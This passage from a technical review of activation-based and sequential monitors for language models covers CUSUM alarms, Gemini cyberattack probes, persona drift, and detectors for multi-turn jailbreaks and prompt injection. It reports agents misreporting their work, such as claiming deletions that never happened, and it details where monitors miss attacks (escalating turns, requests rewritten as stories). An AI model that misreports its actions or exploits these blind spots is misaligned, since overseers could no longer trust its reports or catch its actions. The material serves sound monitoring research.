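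The method has other limits, most of which Young reports. In a 4-billion-parameter model, atoms beat deletion only 48 percent of the time, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory better than in the small model. The formula failed there and in Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a different update rule. The special form of the atoms made no difference in the main setting, where the best outer product extracted from an ordinary autoencoder's features succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for the atoms. In Mamba-2, atoms that matched the model's update did help, by 6.6 points. When Young repeated the training from a different random start, fewer than 1 percent of the atoms reappeared, so a name given to an atom applies only to one training run.

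### Cost, names and assumptions

| Design | Extra cost over an ordinary SAE | What people can name | Assumption about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Training on pairs of activations | Individual features | A fixed group of features stays steady between neighbours |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | About a billion weights for 16,384 features | Features of the new part | Context explains the rest, and the new part is independent over time |
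| Persistent SAE | 16,384 coefficients and a running state | Individual features, fast ones most easily | Each feature fades at its own fixed rate |
| Chunk-level SAE | None, but each code covers a whole passage | Individual features | A passage's average contains what matters |
| WriteSAE | Access to a recurrent model's memory | Individual atoms, for one training run | The model's own gates control forgetting |

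Among the designs for transformers, only Temporal Feature Analysis and the Persistent SAE produce codes that depend on earlier tokens through the dictionary itself. The Persistent SAE is much easier to run as a monitor because it needs only its last state, while Temporal Feature Analysis has to keep and attend to the codes of all earlier tokens.

The two groups also report different results for how well Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs activations. Lubana and colleagues found that it matched ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. It explained 73 percent of the variance on stories, 79 percent on web text and 75 percent on code, compared with 72, 79 and 75 percent for BatchTopK. When Luo and colleagues trained both, Temporal Feature Analysis explained only 62 percent on Gemma and BatchTopK explained 73 percent. The gap was smaller on Pythia, where they explained 91 and 94 percent.

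The two comparisons used different training conditions. Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, while Luo and colleagues trained every method on half a billion. Temporal Feature Analysis has about 15 times as many weights as an ordinary SAE on Gemma and may need more data. Luo and colleagues also used TopK for the new part. Lubana and colleagues had warned that the predictable and new parts compete during training, and that the new part sometimes takes over and makes the predictable part useless. This happened often with TopK on Llama models but rarely on Gemma, and switching to BatchTopK fixed it.

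An equal budget can also mean an equal code size. Luo and colleagues gave every method about 20 sparse features per token, but the predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis has no sparsity limit. On Gemma, its full code had about 3,700 nonzero entries. When its decoder could read only the 20 largest, it explained 29 percent of the variance. This test is harsh because the method was not designed to make the predictable part sparse, but it shows that the match Lubana and colleagues reported depended on thousands of additional numbers per token. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part works about as well with a much smaller attention layer, which would reduce the number of weights but not necessarily the number of active entries. Temporal Feature Analysis can therefore reconstruct activations as well as an ordinary SAE given enough training. At the same training budget, the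 only direct comparison favours the Persistent SAE, but nobody has yet trained both until they stop improving.

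## Monitoring by following static scores over time

A monitor may not need a temporal dictionary, since a simple running average over ordinary SAE features can track a text's subject well. It can score every token with a static probe or feature and combine the scores with a fixed rule. Information about earlier tokens then reaches the monitor only through the model's attention and this rule, and the choice of rule affects which events the monitor detects.

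### Spikes and slow drift

Suppose a probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1 for following instructions from a web page. These are twelve scores from a clean run and from two other runs that start the same way:

| Run | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Spike | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Drift | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 |

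The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also defines a compromise, the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in every window of a fixed length and keeps the highest average. A fourth rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends alarms of this type for deployed models. CUSUM keeps a running total,

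$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Here $x_t$ is the score and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at every token, so the total keeps growing only if the scores stay above $k$ on average. With windows of three tokens and $k=0.25$, the four rules give:

| Rule | Clean | Spike | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
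| Maximum of rolling means | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Highest CUSUM total | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A CUSUM threshold of 0.4 detects both the spike and the drift. In the spike run, the total jumps from 0 to 0.65 at token 9. In the drift run, it climbs unevenly and reaches 0.45 at token 11. The highest single score and the highest window of three in the drift run are no higher than those in the clean run, so neither maximum detects the drift.

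The mean separates the runs only because they are short. If each run continued with 988 clean tokens averaging 0.2, the three means would be 0.2000, 0.2008 and 0.2010.

CUSUM works only if $k$ lies between the average scores before and after the change. With $k=0.35$, the total would rarely build up after a drift to an average of 0.30. With $k=0.15$, it would grow by about 0.05 per token on clean text and always raise an alarm eventually. *SafeDream* (2026), which adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, sets $k$ equal to the average on harmless conversations. This is safe for a few turns, but chance fluctuations would make the total grow roughly as the square root of the number of scores, so a monitor of thousands of tokens needs a larger $k$.

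CUSUM also estimates when the change began, using the point just after the total was last zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to locate adversarial text within a prompt. The estimate is correct in the spike run above, but in the drift run it is token 5, which is two tokens too early.

### Matching the rule to the signal

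With real activations, the best rule for combining step scores into one score per run depends on the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step by its distance from normal steps. Using the highest step score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The mean of the three highest scores often did better on arithmetic, where a mistake disturbed several steps slightly. The maximum did well on agent tasks, where the score was dominated by a single step at which the agent gave up.

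The choice of how to combine scores over time can change a study's conclusion. On one arithmetic dataset, taking the maximum gave an AUROC of 0.631, worse than the 0.669 from a text embedding. Using only the last step also gave 0.669, so activations would have tied with the text embedding.

The rule also has to suit the probe's training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token of each text, then scored every token and kept the maximum. Taking the maximum did worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. A direction fitted at one position may not work at others, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on every token would fail.

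These AUROC scores don't measure how quickly a monitor raises an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) counts the tokens between the start of a false statement and the alarm. A linear probe took 31 tokens, while a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features took 41, so accumulating evidence can be slower if the assumptions about the scores are wrong. A CUSUM with a learned statistic took 11 to 13 tokens for the onsets it caught.

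### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed account of such a monitor in a commercial product. It describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts but also tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request hidden before, after or between large amounts of computer code.

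The mean fails here because, as in the example, a request of 1,000 tokens contributes only about 0.1 percent of an average over 900,000. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem in longer prompts. If it gives each of 30 harmful tokens about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they receive 99 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 9 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

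Kramár and colleagues tried two remedies. Both start by passing each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. MultiMax then takes the highest score from each of several learned directions $v_h$ and adds them up:

$$f=\sum_{h}\max_j\;(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Ordinary tokens can't dilute a maximum, however many there are. The second design calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens,

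$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

and keeps the highest one. Here $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. A harmful passage then competes for weight with at most nine neighbours, and a single odd token has less influence than under MultiMax.

The table gives error rates in percent. "Long" refers to the very long prompts. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and escalate, while the harmless multi-turn conversations are about security but never become malicious.

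| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
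| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

MultiMax found nearly all the long attacks but flagged 7.8 percent of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 directions flagged 82 percent of them. A maximum has many more chances to be wrong on a long text, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds using short ones. The rolling design flagged far fewer harmless prompts, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

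Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. The probe missed 1.3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute. The better designs came close to these error rates when trained only on short prompts.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that escalated over several turns and 42 percent of the harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. A maximum over ten-token windows can't add up weak evidence from different turns. The moving average in the second row missed few escalating attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it barely distinguished them from attacks.

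Kramár and colleagues say that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. They also say it performs better, but their main table gives the selected probe a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

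### Following the assistant persona

A score can also describe a whole conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) measured how closely a model keeps to its usual character. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered questions in 275 roles, such as bard, ghost and consultant, and also without a role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary answers minus the average for the role-played ones. A high projection onto it means the model is acting as its default assistant.

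Lu and colleagues then followed this projection through conversations of up to 15 turns, averaging the activations over each reply. Other language models played the user. In coding and writing conversations, the projection drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users.

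The fall may come mostly from what the user writes at each turn, and little from gradual change inside the model. An embedding of the user's latest message predicted the projection of the next reply well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10). This suggests that $B$ would matter more than $A$ in a DMD model with inputs, although nobody fitted one. A conversation can still lead a model away from its persona step by step, because each user message depends on the earlier ones.

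The axis is also only a rough indicator of danger. When a first turn moved the model away from the assistant end, harmful answers in the second turn became more common, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, and playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the axis affects the model's behavior. Lu and colleagues raised the projection to a fixed minimum whenever it fell below that level. This reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall benchmark performance. The correction is applied to each token separately, so it doesn't require tracking how the conversation reached that point.

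Coding sessions may be less stable than the 15-turn conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They copied each session at several points and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. Models often gave a personal preference where they would normally have said they had none. On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a real session than after meaningless text of the same length.

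The shift was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't depend on the history of one session. Ding and colleagues measured text, not activations, and a change of tone isn't necessarily harmful. But an early shift is a problem for drift alarms, because a baseline taken from the start of a session may already include it.

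### Attractor states in conversation

Conversations between two models can settle into recurring patterns, which researchers call attractor states. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts the best-known example, the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. More than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols and very few distinct words.

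Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply to a vector with a separate embedding model. The trajectories formed by these vectors therefore describe the text, not the debating models' hidden states. When copies of the same model debated, the replies started in a shared region and ended in one typical of that model. When different models debated, each model's replies moved towards its partner's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

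Their main measure of separation is weak evidence for these regions. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of models $A$ and $B$ by the spread $W_A$ of model $A$'s endpoints, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the measure equals

$$1+\frac{W_B}{W_A}+\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average endpoints. It can never be below 1, and two identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. Repeated runs from different random seeds are better evidence, because they ended in similar regions. To show that a region attracts conversations, researchers would also need to push a conversation out of it and see whether it returned.

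A static monitor could detect a known state of this kind by measuring how close each reply is to it. This requires examples of the state, and replies can also be close to it for harmless reasons, such as the user wanting to discuss philosophy.

### Detecting deceptive reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on runs where an agent misreports what it has done. The benchmark, published in October, puts agents under pressure during everyday tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, but told the user it had deleted all the relevant messages. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled false claims, omissions and evasive wording.

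The researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe for each kind of deception on its activations. Each probe scored every token that the agent had written, and the highest score became the score for the run. On real runs by Gemini models, the results were:

| Target | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
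| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Despite the high AUROC, the probe for false claims missed four fifths of them at the strictest threshold. The false-alarm rates are per neutral turn, not per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If the errors were independent, a rate of 2 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28 percent of clean runs, and a rate of 5 percent would do so in 56 percent. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower these figures. The test for false claims had only 37 positive runs.

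Because GLM-4.7-Flash only processed the transcripts, its activations contain no information about Gemini's internal state beyond what the text reveals. The probes are in effect text classifiers built on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. They can therefore be used on models whose activations are private, but the results don't show that Gemini internally represented its reports as deceptive. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare the probes with an ordinary text classifier.

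### Predicting deception before the decisive step

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, also from October, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the acting model's own activations. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The model could either admit this or invent a result. They marked the first step that revealed which it would do and used only activations from earlier steps.

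They averaged the activations over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, so the order of the steps didn't matter. A learned measure of similarity compared this average with those of honest and deceptive training runs. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, the AUROC was 89.4 percent using every step before the decisive one and 90.4 percent without the last seven of those steps.

The second figure can include only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, so the two figures may come from different kinds of runs, and the second doesn't show that the signal was just as strong seven steps earlier. Both figures also depend on knowing which step is decisive, which isn't known during live monitoring. If deceptive runs typically take more or fewer steps to reach the decisive one, the averages could differ for that reason alone.

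In a second test, closer to live monitoring, Li and colleagues applied the same detectors to the first step of each run, then to the first two, and so on. The average AUROC rose from 51.2 percent after one step, about chance, to 80.0 percent after ten. The rise could reflect a growing intention to deceive, or it could reflect problems the agent had run into by then, which would be visible in the transcript. The paper has no text baseline or ordinary linear probe to help distinguish these explanations.

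The researchers also used the detector to decide when to push activations in an honest direction. It flagged 216 of the 250 runs that would have been deceptive and 48 of the 250 that would have been honest. After the push, 121 of the 216 became honest, but 13 of the 48 honest runs did not stay honest. The directions evidently affect behaviour, and intervening on a false alarm can do harm.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), another October study, predicts whether an agent's next call will leak a secret. One probe reads the last token of the input before the agent writes anything, and another takes its maximum score over the agent's private reasoning. The study makes a fairer comparison by also training a simple word-count classifier on the same labelled calls. Without this baseline, readers could not tell whether a probe beat a text monitor only because it was trained on examples.

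### When a direction changes its meaning

All these monitors assume that a direction means the same thing late in a text as it did early. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this assumption can fail. They trained a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The training data included a prompt instructing the model to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the direction wouldn't just track the answer the model was expected to give.

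They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it claims spiritual powers. At several points, they subtracted the score of each non-factual answer from that of the factual one. The difference stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, so the answers the researchers counted as non-factual now scored as more factual.

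A better rule for combining scores can't help if false statements start to receive low scores for falsehood, because the maximum score stays low and a CUSUM total shrinks. Steering was also unreliable, because in some conversations the same push had opposite effects at different points.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation follows the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representation switched back and forth as the speaker changed. It changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction. They tested only a few conversations, several of them deliberately strange, so we don't know how often such changes happen in ordinary use. A developer can check for them by testing a probe on labelled examples from late in long transcripts.

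### When normal behaviour drifts

A drift alarm also needs a stable standard of normal behaviour. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026), Şenol tested CUSUM and other alarms on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track budgets or stock. The alarms used the correctness and quality of the written answers, not activations.

With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60 percent to about 10 percent within twenty turns, even when the questions didn't become harder. So the conversations meant to define normal behaviour were deteriorating from the start. Quality measures gave no clear warning. In GPT-4o-mini, repeated answers became more similar while accuracy fell sharply.

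To remove this decline, Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary and made the questions harder at set points. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini then caught only 1 of 18 changes in Gemma 3 12B and 6 of 18 in Llama-3 70B. It failed partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A revised version caught 14 of 18 in Llama but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change, compared with none of 12 in GPT-4o-mini.

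Short conversations also limit what any such alarm can detect. If a monitor averages $n$ independent right-or-wrong answers, the smallest drop in accuracy it can reliably notice is about

$$\delta=\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sigma_0+z_\beta\sigma_1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, and the $z$ values depend on the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and the detection rate $\beta$. With 20 answers, an initial accuracy of 80 percent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces it to about 5 points. A probe provides many more scores, one per token, but neighbouring scores are correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent scores.

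*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar problem with a CUSUM on agents' outputs, token probabilities and tool use, again without activations. When calibrated on a Qwen model and applied to a Llama model, the CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Neither study tested whether alarms based on activations transfer between models. Such alarms would need at least as much recalibration, because a probe's direction in one model's activation space has no meaning in another's.

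Comparing each score with normal scores from the same part of a text partly corrects for normal drift. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for windows of 64 tokens before accumulating the evidence. Its scores come from token probabilities and repeated phrases, but the same method could be applied to a probe's scores. This correction can only remove drift that depends on position, so it wouldn't prevent false alarms when the Assistant Axis projection falls because a user has started to talk about their feelings.

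## Monitoring with models of order and memory

Suppose a probe scores the four turns of one conversation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and those of another 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores rise in the first and fall in the second, but both have the same mean and maximum. They also have the same highest CUSUM total, which is 0.20 with an allowance of 0.25. CUSUM subtracts the allowance from each score, and its highest total is the largest sum of these differences over any unbroken stretch of turns. Reversing the order of the turns doesn't change those sums. To tell escalation from calming down, a monitor needs to learn which kinds of turns tend to follow which.

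In 2026, several groups published monitors that model order or memory. Their detection rates are often high, but it is less clear how much modeling order contributes to them.

### A prompt injection 350 tokens later

Luo and colleagues tested whether the slow features of their Persistent SAE, whose states fade gradually, retain evidence of a prompt injection after the injected text has ended. They used runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks and some of the text they retrieve contains planted instructions. The agent was Llama 3.3 70B, and a separate small model, Gemma-2-2B, monitored it by rereading the transcripts.

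For each kind of representation, a linear probe was trained at the last token of the untrusted passage to distinguish passages with an injection from clean ones. The same probe was then applied, without retraining, at points up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at the end of the passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. Slow features gave a weaker signal at first and a clearer one at long distances.

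The test included only failed attacks, in which the agent read the planted instruction but didn't carry it out. Luo and colleagues excluded successful attacks because a monitor could recognise those from the malicious action itself, such as a bank transfer. Excluding them makes the test a cleaner measure of memory, but it leaves out the runs that a monitor most needs to catch.

The slow features' own memory can't explain all of this, because even the slowest published examples fade within a few dozen tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same slow features also keep becoming active because Gemma's activations still contain the earlier context. If so, Gemma's attention carries much of that context forward, and the running state averages many weak signals into a usable one. A check on text joined from four subjects fits this explanation. The similarity between slow features' new strengths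 was only 0.03 higher within a subject than across subjects, while the difference for their running states was 0.57.

The comparison omits two simpler monitors. The first is a fixed running average over an ordinary SAE, which identified subjects better than the Persistent SAE when all features were available. The second would run the best static probe at the end of each web page, which the agent's software can locate because it inserted the page, and store the score. For the hotel agent, this would preserve the strongest signal for as long as necessary, but it would also preserve any false alarm.

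The researchers also ran an intervention in which they cut each transcript at various distances after the untrusted passage and asked Gemma whether to flag the transcript for prompt injection. For each representation, they combined the directions of the 128 features that mattered most to the probe into one vector. They added this vector to the activation at the last token of the question, subtracted it in a second run, and measured how far the answer moved between "no" and "yes". The vector from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while the vectors from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects.

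This shows that the slow features' directions influence Gemma's judgement. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the researchers inserted the same vector at the question itself, regardless of how much trace of the injection had survived until then. It is also not evidence about the agent, because Llama produced the transcripts and Gemma only read them.

### Turn order in multi-turn attacks

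Some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several messages that each look fairly harmless. *SafeDream*, published in April, describes a detector that tries to raise an alarm before the model complies. The paper measures how early the alarm comes by its lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers flag as harmful. The detector reads the conversation just before each reply, so even an alarm with a lead of zero comes early enough to block the harmful reply.

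At every turn, the detector compresses the 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's layer 19 activation to 69. Five of these are projections onto directions related to refusing requests, and a small attention module learns the other 64. A two-layer network converts the 69 numbers into a risk score, and CUSUM adds up the scores.

A small transformer predicts the next set of 69 numbers from the earlier turns and the user's latest message. When the CUSUM total is high but still below the threshold, the transformer simulates sixteen three-turn continuations, eight with messages drawn from attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack continuations increase the total much more than the harmless ones, the detector raises an early alarm.

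On the main benchmark, where conversations average about five turns, the detector caught 88.7 percent of attacks, with an average lead of 1.11 turns, and flagged 7.9 percent of harmless conversations. Without the simulated continuations, the average lead was 0.53 turns. The false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

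To keep the detector from relying on topic, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation to match each attack, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns. They then compared three models at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, with the turns in order and shuffled. The GRU in the table is a small recurrent network. The scores are AUROCs:

| Model | In order | Shuffled |
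|---|---|---|
| Transformer over turns | 0.908 | 0.633 |
| GRU over turns | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| Model of single turns | 0.517 | 0.410 |

The researchers conclude that features of single turns are not enough to detect these attacks, but their single-turn baseline was unusually weak. Five published guard models, which also judge each turn separately, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82 on the same benchmark, though they may read the replies as well as the user's messages.

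Another result in *SafeDream* also conflicts with the 0.517. When the researchers removed the transformer from the full detector, which by their account reduces it to single-turn classification, it still caught 83.0 percent of attacks and flagged 9.8 percent of harmless conversations. Any detector with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.75. Single-turn scores therefore seem to be quite informative once CUSUM adds them up. (These ablation results need some caution too. The recall, F1 and false-alarm rates imply between 0.3 and 3.2 harmless conversations per attack, depending on the row, though all rows should use the same data.)

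The shuffled scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. The model that treats every turn separately should give each turn the same score in any order, but its AUROC fell from 0.517 to 0.410. This could have happened if the researchers shuffled the messages and then reran Qwen, which would change the activations because each one depends on the text before it. The transformer's fall to 0.633 could then be partly due to activations from incoherent conversations. The paper also doesn't mention retraining the models on shuffled turns. A model trained only on ordered conversations may fail on shuffled ones because they differ from its training data, even if a model that ignored order could have classified them well.

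Order probably helps here, since escalation defines these attacks. But the 0.39 difference between the transformer and the single-turn model combines the benefit of order with the benefit of seeing more than one turn. Comparing the transformer with a model that receives all the turns at once, without their order, would give a fairer estimate of the benefit of order.

### Drift while the model writes

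A monitor can also follow a single reply as the model writes it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that activations for jailbreak prompts often look like those for harmless prompts, but that activations during the resulting replies move towards those for openly malicious requests. This shift took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B, but happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B.

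Their detector computes two distances for each new token, one from the average activation on harmless instructions and one from the average on malicious ones. The risk is the distance from the harmless average minus the distance from the malicious one. The detector smooths the risk over windows of eight tokens, averages it over eight layers to get $\bar r_t$, and updates a running score:

$$p_t=\alpha\,\bar r_t+(1-\alpha)\,p_{t-1}.$$

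This update is the same as that of a Persistent SAE feature with a persistence coefficient of $1-\alpha$. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks the text so far for harmful content. If it finds none, the score resets and generation continues.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on four open-weight models with twelve published jailbreak methods. Depending on the model, the detector reduced the attacks' average success rate from 52–75 percent to 2–10 percent. They describe this as a 95 percent defence rate, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The average success rate fell by about 92 percent.

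On Vicuna, false alarms rose by 1.5 percentage points on harmless questions that sound sensitive and didn't rise at all on general instructions. The judge accounts for much of this low rate, since false alarms rose by 18.4 points without it. In the full system, the running score triggered the judge an average of 0.47 times per sensitive-sounding question, which means many harmless replies look risky from their activations alone.

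The detector stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after about 86 for the kind it took longest to stop. This may be soon enough to interrupt a long set of harmful instructions, but it would be too late for the hotel agent if its email tool call were only twenty tokens long.

The researchers also tried calling the judge every 40 tokens without tracking activations. False alarms were the same as with the full system, but this added 750 milliseconds to each reply, compared with 190 for the full system. Using the running score to decide when to call the judge therefore saves time. The researchers don't report how many attacks the fixed schedule caught, so it isn't clear whether tracking activations also improves detection.

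TrajGuard makes little use of the trajectory, because its running score measures where recent activations are, not which way they are moving. A reply that started near the malicious average and stayed there would trigger an alarm sooner than one that drifted towards it. Liu and colleagues chose the smoothing rule by hand and didn't test it on shuffled tokens or against a static score with the same judge.

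### How quickly an alarm can come

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, from June 2026, asks how soon any detector could notice that a model has begun to make a false statement. The answer depends on how often the detector may raise a false alarm. If false alarms are on average $\gamma$ tokens apart, a result that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 gives a lower bound on the average delay for large $\gamma$:

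$$\text{delay}\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the detector's inputs during false statements and during true ones, which is the evidence that each token of a false statement provides on average. An alarm requires $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence, so the detector needs at least $\ln\gamma/D$ tokens. The study estimates $D$ at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for $\gamma=100$. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would double this bound.

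The estimate of 1.3 tokens is optimistic because it treats the inputs at successive tokens as independent, although some of them are running averages and overlap. A different way of estimating $D$ gives $D = 2.8$ and a delay of 1.6 tokens.

The study compared detectors on answers that language models had written from source documents, in which people had marked the false passages. At $\gamma=100$ the results were:

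| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| GRU trained on shuffled tokens, with CUSUM | 15.6 | 21% |
| GRU | 13.4 | 30% |
| GRU with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The best learned detector was therefore about nine times slower than the bound, even when it detected the onset. If a missed onset counts as a delay until the end of the text, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens.

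Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from scoring individual tokens better. Switching to a nonlinear score shortened the average detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM shortened it by another 4.5. Replacing that combination with the GRU shortened it by 1.9 more, which was within the margin of error. Each average includes only the onsets that the detector caught. The nonlinear detector caught 40 percent and the GRU with CUSUM only 24 percent, so the GRU's average may be lower partly because it missed the harder cases.

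The shuffled-order control is more informative, because both versions of the GRU caught a similar share of onsets. Training on tokens in their real order reduced the delay from 15.6 to 11.5 tokens, a much smaller reduction than a better score gave.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is a high rate. The texts average about 126 tokens, so a clean one would produce more than one false alarm on average, and a 10,000-token run of the hotel agent would produce about 100. The study still attributes the low share of caught onsets to the difficulty of detecting them with few false alarms. An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, which may explain why the GRU with CUSUM caught more onsets when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms, with its share rising from 19 percent at $\gamma=50$ to 32 percent at $\gamma=200$.

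To explain the gap between the detectors and the bound, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* calculates that the GRU's score provides 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5. That shortfall by itself would raise the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score can't help, and adding inputs or penalising fluctuations on true statements didn't help either. Much of the 3.5 comes from differences in how widely the inputs vary, and a score that responds to changes in their average can't use those differences.

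The inputs were statistics of the text, token probabilities from the model that wrote it, and scores for whether the source documents support each statement. They did not include activations. The bound for a monitor that reads activations could be higher or lower, and calculating it requires estimating $D$ for activations.

### DMD and switching models as monitors

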